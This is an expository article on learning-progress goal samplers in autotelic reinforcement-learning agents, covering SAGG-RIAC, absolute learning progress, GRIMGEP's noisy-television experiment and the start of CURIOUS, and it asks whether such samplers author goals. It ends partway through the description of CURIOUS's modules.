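# Learning-progress goal samplers in autotelic agents, and whether they author any goals

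## What does a goal sampler do inside an agent that sets its own goals?

An autotelic agent is a machine-learning system that selects, and sometimes generates, the goals on which it trains. Work on such agents began in developmental robotics, which takes infant learning as its model, and has since combined with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Every autotelic agent needs a goal sampler, a rule that gives each available goal a probability of being practised next. Many samplers favour the goals with the most learning progress, meaning those on which the agent's ability is changing fastest.

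### One cycle of practice

For example, Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, used a simulated arm with 15 joints, 50 units long, that moves in a plane. The system starts with no model of how turning the joints moves the hand. Its goals are points in a rectangle of 150 by 300 units. The arm can reach less than a ninth of that rectangle, and the system has to discover this by trying.

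The arm begins in a slightly bent rest position, and the sampler draws a point. Most draws come from parts of the rectangle where recent attempts have gone noticeably better or worse than earlier ones, but some come from the whole rectangle. Suppose the point lies 40 units from the hand.

The system then moves the hand towards the point in small steps along a straight line. For each step, it looks up the effects of earlier joint movements in similar postures and uses them to compute the movement that should take the hand in the right direction. If the hand ends up too far from the predicted position, the system makes 20 small random movements around its current posture to gather better data there. The attempt ends when the hand arrives or a timeout expires, which the experimenters set at one and a half times the movement that the goal requires. A limit is needed because most points in the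 rectangle are out of reach.

Next comes the score:

competence = − (distance from hand to goal at the end) ÷ (distance from hand to goal at the start)

An attempt scores 0 if the hand reaches the goal and −1 if the hand ends up farther away than it began. If the hand starts 40 units from the goal and stops 10 units short, the score is −0.25. Dividing the remaining distance by the starting distance puts near and far goals on the same scale.

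The system then updates its policy, which turns a situation into an action, and its sampler. Every small movement, helpful or not, has added to the record the posture, the change in the joints and the resulting change in the hand's position. The policy will use this enlarged record in the next attempt, so even a miss provides information about the places where the hand actually went. To update the sampler, the system adds the score to the history of the part of the rectangle where the goal lay, recomputes how much competence there has been changing, and adjusts the probabilities for the next draw accordingly. The arm then returns to rest and the cycle starts again.

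Early in a run of 30,000 small movements, the sampler drew almost only points the arm could not reach. Later, most draws fell inside the half-circle the arm can cover, though nobody had marked that area for the system.

### Goals, goal spaces and the word "autotelic"

Most of this vocabulary comes from a survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), which defines a goal as a compact representation paired with an achievement function that measures progress towards what is represented. For the arm, the representation is a pair of coordinates and the achievement function is the distance measure above. For other agents, a goal may be an image that the camera view should come to match, or a sentence such as "grow any blue object", with a classifier that returns yes or no as the achievement function.

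The pair simplifies a definition from psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. Colas and colleagues take commitment to mean that the representation directly influences behaviour. This is a weak requirement, and the arm meets it because each point governs its movements during the attempt, even though the arm drops the point at the timeout. We can call a goal that an agent takes up for a training episode a "practice goal", whether or not achieving it matters beyond that episode.

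The goal space is the set of goals the agent can draw from, each with a test for whether it has been achieved. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and the current goal as inputs, so the agent acts differently in the same state when the goal differs. In the arm, the stored movements and the calculation based on them serve as this policy; in later agents it is usually a neural network. Competence is how well the agent currently achieves a given goal, measured as a success rate or as a negative distance to the goal. The curriculum is the sequence of goals the sampler draws, which nobody specified in advance for the arm.

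"Autotelic" combines the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal). In psychology, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who named the state of absorption called flow, used the word for activities that people pursue for their own sake. Colas and colleagues later proposed it for agents. In their fullest statement, autotelic agents represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. Their working criterion is much weaker, since any architecture in which the agent selects its goals qualifies. Simple autotelic agents take the goal representations, the range of valid goals and the achievement functions as given. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, also use the word broadly, for the capacity to generate, discover *or* select goals. The arm is autotelic under both the working criterion and this broader definition.

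Colas and colleagues discuss a case that shows how permissive the criterion is. Agent57 is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that, at the start of each training episode, automatically selects a number that sets the balance between an external reward and an internal reward for exploration. Its designers did not speak of goals, but Agent57 is autotelic if we read that number as a goal and count the selecting mechanism as part of the agent. This reading requires no change to the code, so we can learn little from the label alone about whose goals they are.

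### The goal exploration process

The arm's cycle is an example of an intrinsically motivated goal exploration process, a general scheme that Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017) set out in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*. "Intrinsically motivated" means that the reward for selecting a goal comes from the agent's own record of learning, not from success at an assigned task.

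The scheme has two loops that run side by side. In the exploration loop:

1. The goal sampler draws a goal from the goal space.
2. An exploration policy acts, and the system records the whole trajectory of states and actions.
3. The achievement function for that goal scores the trajectory.
4. A further function turns the score, together with the stored history, into an intrinsic reward for having selected that goal.
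5. The results update the exploration policy, the sampler and the store of data.

The other loop trains a slower, more exact policy from the same store, which the agent uses when a person later asks for a particular goal. This loop may also revise the goal space.

The scores in steps 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. The achievement score measures how well the agent's attempt went, while the intrinsic reward measures the selection of the goal. The reward can be high even after a poor attempt, as long as earlier attempts at similar goals were worse. A sampler based on learning progress therefore does not favour the goals the agent is best at.

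The scheme also lets the agent score one trajectory against every goal in the space, including goals it was not attempting. Forestier and colleagues give the example of a learner that tries to push an object to the right but pushes it to the left. It fails at its goal but learns how to push the object left. The agent therefore learns to achieve more goals than the sampler drew.

The scheme puts few constraints on how to compute the intrinsic reward, which could measure the novelty of outcomes, progress in predicting them, or progress in competence. SAGG-RIAC, the architecture behind the reaching arm, and the later algorithms CURIOUS, ALP-GMM and MAGELLAN can all be read as instances of the scheme that use progress in competence. They differ chiefly in how they estimate that progress and turn it into probabilities. Goal selection can even ignore the intrinsic reward. Forestier and colleagues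 built a variant that picks among its goal spaces at random but is otherwise unchanged, and it performed surprisingly well when every goal space was relevant to what the agent could learn. Without its progress-based sampler, an agent still has a goal space, tests of achievement and a policy that improves.

### Four decisions, and the one the sampler makes

Colas and colleagues list four things that an autotelic agent may have to learn: how to represent goals, which representations count as valid goals, the distribution to draw goals from, and the achievement function. Representation and validity determine which goals exist. The list has no entry for how much a goal matters.

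That this is a separate decision comes out clearly in Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They judge a whole curriculum by the quantity

*J* = E[ Σ *w*(*m*) *P*(*m*) ]

where the sum runs over all tasks *m*, *P*(*m*) is the learner's performance on *m* when training ends, *w*(*m*) is the importance assigned to *m*, and E averages over the element of chance in training. Their tasks can stand for goals here, and *w* is then the goal weight. The weights belong to the yardstick. If the owner of the arm wants it only for a narrow strip near the base, the weights outside the strip fall to zero and the same training run earns a different mark, although nothing in the run itself has changed.

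With the weights added, an autotelic system contains four decisions. The reaching arm settles them as follows.

| Decision | In the reaching arm | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Which goals exist | Points in a rectangle of 150 by 300 units | The experimenters |
| What counts as achieving a goal | Distance left at the end, relative to distance at the start | The experimenters |
| How much each goal matters | Average miss over 100 test points, all within reach and all counted equally | The experimenters |
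| Which goal to practise next | A random point, usually from a region where competence has been changing | The goal sampler |

The entry for goal weights is inferred from how Baranes and Oudeyer tested their method, because they did not write down any *w*. They compared it with other methods on 100 points spread evenly over the reachable area, which in effect gave every reachable point the same weight and every unreachable point none. The sampler had no access to that test, and during a stage like the early one described above, nearly all its draws are points of zero weight. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) explicitly uses the sum of performances over all tasks as its objective. The designers chose this sum because a beginner may have no success on the final, hardest task, in which case performance on that task alone would give no useful feedback. They assumed that the final task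 includes elements of the earlier ones. The program that schedules the tasks works under the sum they chose.

The limits of the goal space also affect how well the agent learns. Baranes and Oudeyer enlarged the rectangle in steps, up to 900 times the reachable area. Their method worked in spaces up to about 100 times that area, but in larger ones it learned less efficiently than a method that moved the joints at random. They concluded that a human supervisor still has to set at least rough limits.

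Some agents more advanced than the arm make decisions that the experimenters made here. They may learn a goal space from the images they have seen, or learn their own achievement functions, and one algorithm, IMAGINE, forms new goals by recombining the language of old ones. But in these systems other components do this extra work, and the sampler still draws from whatever space they supply. According to Colas and colleagues, only a few architectures learn all four things on their list.

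The harder case is an agent whose components are not separate. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov and colleagues, 2025), a small language model wrote a goal for itself after reading the user's message and before solving any task. That goal was not on any list beforehand, so a single step both created and selected it. The arm's sampler only selects goals. Every point it can draw was in the rectangle before the first attempt, and a user could still set a point the sampler never drew as a goal for the arm after training.

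*Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that in methods of this family an engineered signal or generator still defines what developmental progress is. Forestier and colleagues describe the same family as agents that generate, select and order their own goals. Both descriptions are partly right about the arm, since engineers supplied the rectangle, the distance measure and the test points, but none of them told the arm which point to try next. The question is whether a sampler that makes only that last decision shares in authoring the agent's goals or just schedules practice on goals that other people have authored. This is hard to settle partly because there is no agreement on what authoring a goal requires.

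## How is learning progress measured, and why prefer it to novelty or difficulty?

The reaching arm's sampler favours regions where competence has recently changed. The quantity that matters for its choice, however, lies in the future: how much better the agent would become at a goal by practising it from now on. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress in this forward-looking way. Let P(t) be the probability that the agent achieves a given goal after t training episodes. The learning progress on that goal over the next k episodes of practice is

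LP = P(t + k) − P(t)

If practice would raise the success rate from 20% to 50%, LP is 0.3.

### Past change as a stand-in

Nobody can measure P(t + k) at time t. The agent could practise the goal k times to find out, but that would use up the very practice the measurement was meant to direct, and it would have to do the same for every other goal. Most samplers therefore use the change over the last k episodes instead:

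LP ≈ P(t) − P(t − k)

Ranking goals by past progress assumes that learning will continue at roughly its recent pace. Pappalardo and colleagues list several ways in which this assumption fails. Past scores contain chance variation, and some are old. Even a perfectly accurate score describes the learner's past, and a success rate that has just climbed from 0.6 to 0.95 can rise by only another 0.05. If the agent has never made progress on a goal, its history gives no reason to rank that goal above or below any other. A goal that no amount of practice will achieve and a goal that is one missing skill away from being learnable both have zero past progress.

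The two formulas differ in another way. The same paper distinguishes the task on which performance changes from the task whose practice caused the change. In the arm, every stored movement can improve later attempts at nearby points, so competence at a point may rise while the agent is practising elsewhere. The past-change formula credits that rise to the point where it appeared, even if practice there contributed little.

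### Four goals and the absolute value

Suppose an agent has four goals, and the sampler compares its success rates on each goal in two successive windows (blocks of recent attempts).

| Goal | Earlier window | Later window | LP | ALP | Probability of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Improving | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
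| Forgotten | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.37 |

ALP is absolute learning progress, the size of the change whatever its sign:

ALP = | P(t) − P(t − k) |

The sampler shares 20% of its draws equally among the four goals, which gives each a probability of 0.05. It divides the other 80% in proportion to ALP. The four ALP values add up to 0.5, so the improving goal receives a further 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.48 and the forgotten goal a further 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.32.

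If progress were signed and negative values were set to zero, the improving goal would get 0.85 of the practice. The forgotten goal would get 0.05, the same as the impossible one, although the agent has already shown that it can achieve it. Forgetting is common in agents that use one neural network for all their goals, because an update that helps with one goal can worsen performance on another. Pappalardo and colleagues interpret the absolute value as a correction to the stand-in, because a recent decline is evidence that renewed practice may help.

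The correction is rough because it relies on the size of a loss to indicate how much practice would recover, and it works only while performance is declining. If the success rate settles at 0.7 in both windows, ALP falls to zero and the goal drops back to 0.05, even though the agent is still worse at that goal than before.

The uniform 20% keeps the records up to date. Without it, the agent would never again attempt a goal whose ALP had reached zero, so the sampler could not detect that an impossible goal had become possible or that the agent was getting worse at a mastered one. *GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) uses the same split but first raises each ALP to an adjustable power. With a power of 2, the improving goal's share in the example rises to 0.60 and the forgotten goal's falls to 0.30. Gaven and colleagues start with entirely random choices and reduce the random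 share to 20%. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* describes an idealised case in which practice moves from task to task as each learning curve steepens and then flattens, and becomes uniform again once all the curves are flat.

### Noise and the length of the window

The table uses exact success rates, but a real sampler has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts. A fifth goal might be to call a coin toss, which the agent achieves half the time by luck. Its true learning progress is zero. With ten attempts per window, the agent might succeed four times in one window and six in the next, which gives an ALP of 0.2. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the measured ALP is about 0.18. If we add this goal to the other four at that value, it takes about a quarter of all practice.

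The coin-toss goal has a positive average score partly because the score uses the absolute value of progress. Signed progress would average zero, because chance rises and falls would cancel out.

The size of the error also depends on the success rate. With the same ten-attempt windows, a goal with a steady success rate of 0.98 has an average ALP of only about 0.03, and an impossible goal has an ALP of zero because every attempt fails. Chance therefore inflates ALP most for goals of middling difficulty, so a sampler that uses short windows will partly select goals by their difficulty instead of the agent's progress on them.

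Longer windows reduce the error, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts. For the coin-toss goal, the average spurious ALP falls to about 0.09 with 40 attempts per window and to 0.06 with 100. Longer windows also make real improvement easier to detect. If a success rate rises by 0.01 with each attempt, the averages of two adjacent ten-attempt windows differ by 0.10, which is less than the noise on the coin-toss goal. With 40 attempts per window, they differ by 0.40, which is well above the noise.

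The drawback is delay. Over those 80 attempts the success rate has climbed from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the sampler gets its clearest signal when there is little left to learn. The delay is longest for rarely sampled goals. A goal with a probability of 0.05 comes up about once in 20 episodes, so two ten-attempt windows take about 400 episodes to fill. The improving goal, with a probability of 0.53, fills them in about 38.

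Samplers can reduce this trade-off. Some fit a slope to the recent scores or use a moving average. Others interrupt training to test the agent on every goal, which keeps the estimates up to date and also detects improvement that came from practising something else. Gaven and colleagues note that such testing becomes impractical when there are many separate goals and is impossible in a continuous space, which has infinitely many. SAGG-RIAC and CURIOUS pool attempts at related goals, so that each estimate uses more data.

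### Novelty, prediction error and intermediate difficulty

Learning progress is hard to measure, so it needs some advantage over signals that are easier to compute. Novelty is one of the easiest. A novelty-based sampler favours goals that are rare in the agent's experience so far, and because it needs no record of success, it can rank goals the agent has never achieved. A well-known weakness is the "noisy TV" problem. A television that shows an endless series of random pictures always offers something new, so an agent that takes those pictures as goals will keep trying to bring about views it cannot control.

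Prediction error has a similar weakness. An agent rewarded for finding situations that its world model predicts badly will keep watching the television for as long as the pictures are random. Rewarding a *fall* in prediction error removes the attraction, because practice does not make random pictures more predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) applies this idea in Learning Progress Monitoring, a method that uses two networks to track how much the agent's model is improving. In tests with noise in the environment and noise triggered by the agent's own actions, the method explored more efficiently than methods that reward prediction error or distribution similarity. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, agents with rewards based on uncertainty or distribution similarity do eventually leave the noise, but they need a lot of experience and computation to do so. Because Learning Progress Monitoring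 rewards exploration and does not choose goals, its results support the principle more than any particular goal sampler.

Intermediate difficulty is the most serious competitor, because it too depends on competence. The reasoning is that an agent gets no useful feedback from goals it always fails and needs no new ability for goals it always achieves. A recent example is ULEE, which Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, designed to prepare an agent for tasks that nobody has specified yet. ULEE gives the agent several episodes to get used to a goal and counts only the last few:

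difficulty = 1 − success rate over the last K episodes

ULEE measures a goal's difficulty as the fraction of the agent's last K attempts that fail, so three successes in the last five attempts give a difficulty of 0.4. A separate search policy, which earns more reward for reaching harder states, collects candidate goals. A network then predicts each candidate's difficulty, and the sampler draws at random from those between a lower and an upper bound, or from all the candidates if none fall in that range. In simulated grid worlds, ULEE did better than training from scratch and better than the alternative curricula that Pappalardo tried.

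Difficulty is easier to estimate than progress. It requires only one success rate, whereas progress is the difference between two, which has twice the variance of a single rate when all are measured over windows of equal size. Difficulty can also differ between two goals on which progress is zero. An impossible goal has a difficulty of 1, so any upper bound below 1 excludes it.

Difficulty fails as a signal on the coin-toss goal, because the goal's difficulty stays at 0.5 and so remains inside any band around the middle however long the agent practises. An ALP sampler with short windows also wastes practice on this goal, but only because of measurement error, which more attempts reduce, whereas they only confirm that the difficulty is 0.5. Difficulty fails in the same way on a goal where the agent's success rate has plateaued at a middling level. Pappalardo's grid worlds contain irrelevant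 objects and rules that lead to dead ends, which are a different hazard from outcomes decided by chance. If every middling goal in a goal space is on its way to being learned, difficulty may well be the better signal, since it is easier to compute and settles faster.

### GRIMGEP and the television

Kovač and colleagues built the noisy television into an experiment. Their agent moves through three simulated rooms containing 14 objects, which it sees through a camera. Its goals are images it has already seen, and it tries to reproduce the same view. It starts in the room with the television, facing a clock, and one of its actions switches the television on or off. When the television is on, it shows one of 50,000 photographs, and the photograph has a 10% chance of changing at each step. The agent cannot choose the photograph, so a goal that shows a particular one is almost impossible to achieve.

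The experiments tested two existing novelty-based samplers. CountBased reduces every image to a coarse 3 × 3 version and favours goals whose coarse version has appeared least often. Skew-Fit trains a model on the images seen so far and favours images to which the model assigns low probability. An adjustable setting controls how strongly it favours them.

GRIMGEP wraps around such a sampler and limits its choice in three steps:

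1. It sorts all the images seen so far into clusters, using features from an object detector that other researchers had already trained.
2. For each cluster, it averages the agent's scores in each recent epoch (a round of training), splits this history into two halves, and takes the absolute difference between their means as the ALP.
3. It draws a cluster by the 80/20 rule, and the novelty-based sampler then picks a goal from inside that cluster.

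The agent measures its success with a network that keeps learning during training, so GRIMGEP recomputes the old scores with the latest version of that network before comparing them. Otherwise, a change in the network could be mistaken for a change in competence. In a cluster of television pictures, competence should stay low and flat, so absolute learning progress (ALP) should be small.

To evaluate the agents, the experimenters used 20 goal images that covered every object except the television. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the objects in the agent's final view match those in the goal image. These are the averages over 15 runs at epoch 1,000:

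| Novelty-based sampler | Score alone | Score with GRIMGEP | Television goals alone | Television goals with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBased | 0.15 | 0.48 | 80% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, weak preference for novelty | 0.33 | 0.52 | 45% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, strong preference for novelty | 0.37 | 0.54 | 23% | 15% |

All three improvements in score were statistically significant. Without GRIMGEP, the agents also lost earlier skills while they kept practising television goals.

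A further test suggests that learning progress accounts for only part of this. Kovač and colleagues ran a version of GRIMGEP with CountBased that ignored ALP and drew clusters uniformly. This version did not oversample the television either. Early in training, many clusters consisted mostly of views of the clock in front of the starting position, so a uniform draw seldom landed on the television. It landed on the clock far too often, however, and the agent explored little beyond the first room. With ALP, the agent went on to practise in the other rooms and achieved a higher final score. In this experiment, clustering was enough to keep the agent from fixating on the television, and ALP mainly drew it away from what it could already do.

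The experiment has other limits. It took place entirely in simulation, and the object detector gave GRIMGEP an initial advantage in distinguishing parts of the scene. The experimenters also chose to give television goals no weight in the test set, and the agent could not see that choice. More generally, Kovač and colleagues caution that this kind of exploration ignores human preferences and would have no bias towards morally or socially acceptable behaviour.

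### What the progress is progress in

Learning progress can be computed from any score that changes as the agent learns, and researchers have changed the score more than once. Kovač and colleagues trace the idea back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 described curious systems that build models of their surroundings. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) developed it into a mechanism called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which rewards a robot for reducing its prediction error over a window of time. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) set out a typology of computational approaches to intrinsic motivation. Later systems, including the reaching arm, replaced progress in prediction with progress in competence at goals.

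In 2012, Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer framed the choice of what to practise as the problem of a "strategic student" who has limited time to learn several topics and wants the highest possible mean score. An extra hour should go to the topic where it raises the mean most, so the rate of progress matters more than the current score or the novelty of the topic. Lopes and Oudeyer treated the student's decision as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each topic is a machine, and the progress measured on it is the payout. They showed that working from easier topics to harder ones is optimal under certain conditions, and used the bandit method to approximate the best allocation more generally. The student decides how to divide the time but does not choose the topics, which all count equally toward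 the mean.

Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, dropped success from the measure entirely. Their agent learns a set of skills, each tied to a goal that starts out as little more than a label. A network called a discriminator observes the agent's state and estimates the probability that the agent is pursuing each goal. If the discriminator gives the true goal a probability of 0.6, its error on that goal is 0.4. For every other goal, the error is the probability that goal was given.

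Diversity Progress is the fall in this error between an earlier window and a recent one, averaged over *all* the goals and credited to the goal the agent has just practised. A goal therefore scores well if practising it makes the whole set of behaviours easier to tell apart, so the measure includes some effects on other goals that a goal-by-goal estimate misses. The formula has one setting for the gap between the windows and another for the number of readings averaged in each, so the experimenter can adjust delay and smoothing separately.

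Lintunen and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. In three environments with 20 skills and five runs each, the sampler kept practising a broad range of goals, whereas an older method narrowed to a handful. In one environment, a simulated running robot, the skills were easier to tell apart after 100 epochs than those of an agent that chose its goals uniformly. That comparison is based on plots of the agent's behaviour, and both agents eventually learned distinguishable skills. The method uses signed progress, so it does not favour skills that the agent is forgetting. Lintunen and colleagues plan to test a version that uses absolute progress.

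An agent trained this way could make steady progress towards falling over in 20 clearly different ways, and each would count as learning by the discriminator's standard, which the designers chose. Lintunen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers and their community usually decide subjectively which skills are "interesting".

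## How do SAGG-RIAC and CURIOUS divide up the goals and choose among them?

In a continuous goal space, the same goal almost never comes up twice, so an agent cannot track progress on each goal separately. SAGG-RIAC and CURIOUS therefore measure progress over groups of goals. SAGG-RIAC, the architecture behind the reaching arm, forms its groups by dividing the goal space as it learns, while in CURIOUS, which followed six years later, the designer defines them in advance. Pappalardo cites both systems as part of an existing line of work on learning progress, and Gaven and colleagues designed MAGELLAN to overcome the limits of methods like these.

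### The two levels of SAGG-RIAC

SAGG-RIAC stands for Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The second half refers to an earlier algorithm, RIAC, which divided up the space of a robot's possible *movements* and favoured the parts where its predictions were improving fastest. But a robot with many joints can produce the same result in many ways, and RIAC could spend a long time on these variations. Baranes and Oudeyer give the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions. SAGG-RIAC therefore divides up the space of *results*. This space is also much smaller, with two dimensions for the 15-joint arm compared with 30 for the joint positions and their changes.

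Learning runs on two levels. The higher level chooses a goal, once per attempt. The lower level chooses the movements that should lead there and improves the robot's model of its own body along the way. When the attempt ends, the higher level receives a competence score. In the standard version this is the negative squared distance between the goal *y*<sub>g</sub> and the point reached, *y*<sub>f</sub>:

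C = −‖*y*<sub>g</sub> − *y*<sub>f</sub>‖²

The goal counts as reached if C is above a tolerance ε, a small negative number. Competence is then 0; otherwise it equals C. With ε = −0.01, a miss of 0.05 units gives C = −0.0025 and scores 0, while a miss of 0.5 units scores −0.25. The experiments with the arm and the four-legged robot described below used the unsquared distance relative to the starting distance.

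The higher level then updates the *interest* of the region in which the goal lay. It takes the last ζ goals tried there, splits them into an older and a newer half, and computes

interest = | (sum of older competences) − (sum of newer competences) | ÷ ζ

Suppose ζ is 10, the five older scores add up to −4 and the five newer ones to −2. The interest is then 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20. Mean competence has risen by 0.4, from −0.8 to −0.4, but the formula gives half of that because it divides each half-window sum by the length of the whole window. Interest is therefore a region's ALP multiplied by a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of region because it is the same everywhere. Baranes and Oudeyer chose the absolute value partly to account for damage, such as a broken body part.

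### How the regions form

At the start the whole goal space is one region. Once the number of goals tried in a region passes a fixed limit (50 for the arm), the algorithm cuts it in two. It generates a number of random candidate cuts, each of which consists of one coordinate and a threshold on it, and keeps the one with the highest value of

quality = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × | interest₁ − interest₂ |

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of past goals on either side. A cut that separates 25 goals from 25 others, with a difference in interest of 0.1, has a quality of 62.5. A cut that isolates five goals from 45 has a quality of only 45, even if the difference in interest is twice as large. The rule thus looks for contrasts in progress but resists carving off slivers on the strength of a few attempts.

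Every cut follows a single coordinate, so the regions are always boxes, and it takes many boxes to approximate the half-circle that the arm can reach. This explains why nearly all the arm's goals were out of reach during one phase early in training. A large box of unreachable points could include a narrow strip along its edge that the arm had already mastered, and the good scores from that strip gave the new box a high average competence. As the sampler drew more points from the rest of the box, nearly all of them failed and the average fell. Because interest depends on the absolute value of the change in competence, this fall made the box interesting. The sampler kept drawing from such boxes until further cuts had separated the strips from the rest. A region's measured competence can change simply because the sampler has drawn a different mix of goals from it, and here it fell without the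 arm forgetting anything.

A region needs dozens of scored attempts before its interest can be estimated reliably, so Baranes and Oudeyer added two sources of extra scores. They placed five subgoals on the straight line to each goal and scored the arm on each one. They also counted every position the hand passed through as a goal reached with full competence. Together, these additions produce an area of high scores around the places the hand has been, and this area expands as the arm learns.

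### Three ways of drawing a goal

Once there are at least two regions, the sampler draws each goal in one of three modes. The percentages are typical values that the experimenter can change.

- In 70% of draws, it picks a region according to its interest and then a random point inside that region.
- In 20%, it picks a random point from the whole goal space.
- In 10%, it picks a region according to its interest and then a point close to the goal in that region on which the robot has done worst.

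To turn interest into probability, the algorithm first subtracts the lowest interest of any region:

P(region *n*) = (interest<sub>n</sub> − lowest interest) ÷ Σ (interest<sub>i</sub> − lowest interest)

The table applies this to three regions. Its last column combines the three modes on the assumption that the regions have equal areas.

| Region | Interest | After subtraction | Probability by interest | Share of all draws |
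|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Region C has some interest, but the subtraction removes it, and the mode that targets the worst attempt uses the same region probabilities. Only the uniform mode can select goals in C. That mode draws points rather than regions, so how often it selects C depends on C's size. If C covered nine-tenths of the goal space, it would get 18% of all draws.

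The subtraction matters most just after the first cut, when there are only two regions. The region with the higher interest then gets every draw that depends on interest, even if the two values are 0.20 and 0.19. Without uniform draws, a small error in the first estimates could keep the robot out of half its goal space for some time.

### The arm, the quadruped and the fishing rod

Baranes and Oudeyer compared SAGG-RIAC on the simulated arm with three alternatives. The first was the same except that it chose its goals at random. The second had no goals and made small random joint movements (motor babbling). The third was the original RIAC. The comparison with random goals matters most here because only the sampler differs. The other two mainly test whether a robot should set itself goals at all. Each result is the mean distance by which the hand misses the 100 test points, averaged over 15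 runs.

When the goal space included little beyond the arm's reach, both methods that set goals clearly outperformed both that did not. SAGG-RIAC also learned faster than random goal choice and ended with a smaller error. In a space 100 times the size of the reachable area, only SAGG-RIAC learned efficiently, since random choice spent most of its time on unreachable points. But SAGG-RIAC needed 10,000 small movements to overtake motor babbling in that space, compared with 5,000 in smaller ones. A stricter timeout also helped it by ending an attempt once several rounds of local exploration had failed to bring the hand closer.

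Another series of experiments used arms with 7, 15 or 30 joints, whose segments were either all equal or shorter towards the hand. The goal space was again more than nine times the reachable area. To make the test harder, the experimenters no longer gave credit for every position the hand passed through. They trained each arm for 200,000 movements. SAGG-RIAC had the lowest error on all the arms, and its final advantage on one 15-joint arm was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Random goals did better than both methods without goals on the arms with 15 and 30 joints, but with seven joints, motor babbling was ahead of random goals for much of the run. On the more complex arms, part of SAGG-RIAC's advantage over babbling therefore came from having goals at all, and its sampler added to that advantage.

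The researchers also tested the method on a real arm with eight joints and cheap motors, whose movements were off by 20% on average. The goal space was the area visible to an overhead camera, more than three times the area the arm could reach. After 57 goals, the sampler was choosing mostly reachable points. The run was not compared with another sampling method, so it shows that the method tolerates noise but not how much the sampler helped.

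The quadruped was a simulated four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Each motor followed a sine wave, and the robot chose the amplitude and phase of each wave, which gave it 24 parameters to set. A goal was a position on the ground and a direction to face after a fixed time. The experimenters set wide limits on the goal space and later found that it was more than 25 times the size of the region the robot could reach. After 10,000 trials, the methods without goals had moved the robot no more than 2.5 units sideways, and random goals extended that range only slightly. SAGG-RIAC reached 7.5 units. On 100 test goals, it was already more accurate than the other three methods after 1,000 trials. Random goals were the second most accurate by the end.

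In the last experiment, a simulated arm with four joints swung a fishing rod with a flexible line. The robot set the speed of each joint, and the goal was the point where the float should touch the water. The float could reach a disc with a radius of 1 inside a square with sides of 6. Over ten runs, SAGG-RIAC was significantly more accurate than motor babbling from about 1,000 successful casts onwards. Its error rose slightly after 6,000 casts, because the robot had discovered new ways to reach points it had already mastered, and its model temporarily mixed up the old and new ones. Motor babbling was the only alternative tested, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from having goals and how much from choosing among them.

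*Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer, 2011) describes another fishing experiment, in which SAGG-RIAC did less well. It used a simulated arm with six joints and 24 movement parameters. When the goal space was made 20 times larger, SAGG-RIAC failed to distinguish reachable areas from unreachable ones within 5,000 movements. Adding a simulated teacher that demonstrated a successful cast every 150 movements largely solved the problem, but the teacher was unrealistically good, since it had information about what the robot could reach and moved in the same way as the robot. SAGG-RIAC's failure without the teacher shows that the reaching arm's success in a space 100 times too large does not carry over to every robot. One likely reason is that each cast gives only one landing point, whereas the reaching arm collected scores all along its path.

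### What "self-generation" generates

Baranes and Oudeyer call the work of the higher level the "self-generation" of goals. Each goal the algorithm generates is a point in a task space that engineers have specified. The point consists of two numbers for the arm and the fishing rod, and three for the quadruped. The algorithm also creates the regions, but it uses them only to keep statistics, and the robot never tries to achieve a region.

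Baranes and Oudeyer assume in their experiments that the robot starts with a task space of few dimensions, and they expect a person to choose its variables in engineering applications. For robots that have to develop without such help, they propose a third level of learning, which would generate whole task spaces and choose among them by overall progress. Drawing a point may or may not count as authorship, but SAGG-RIAC never produces a new kind of goal, so an arm that draws hand positions will never draw the goal of moving quietly.

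### CURIOUS and its modules

CURIOUS carries out half of that proposal. It chooses among several task spaces by their progress, but people still supply the spaces. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, placed a simulated robot arm in front of a table with two cubes and gave it four *modules*. A module is a goal space with its own test of success:

- Reach: bring the gripper to a point in space.
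- Push: move the first cube to a point on the table.
- Pick and Place: move the first cube to a point in space.
- Stack: put the first cube on top of the second.

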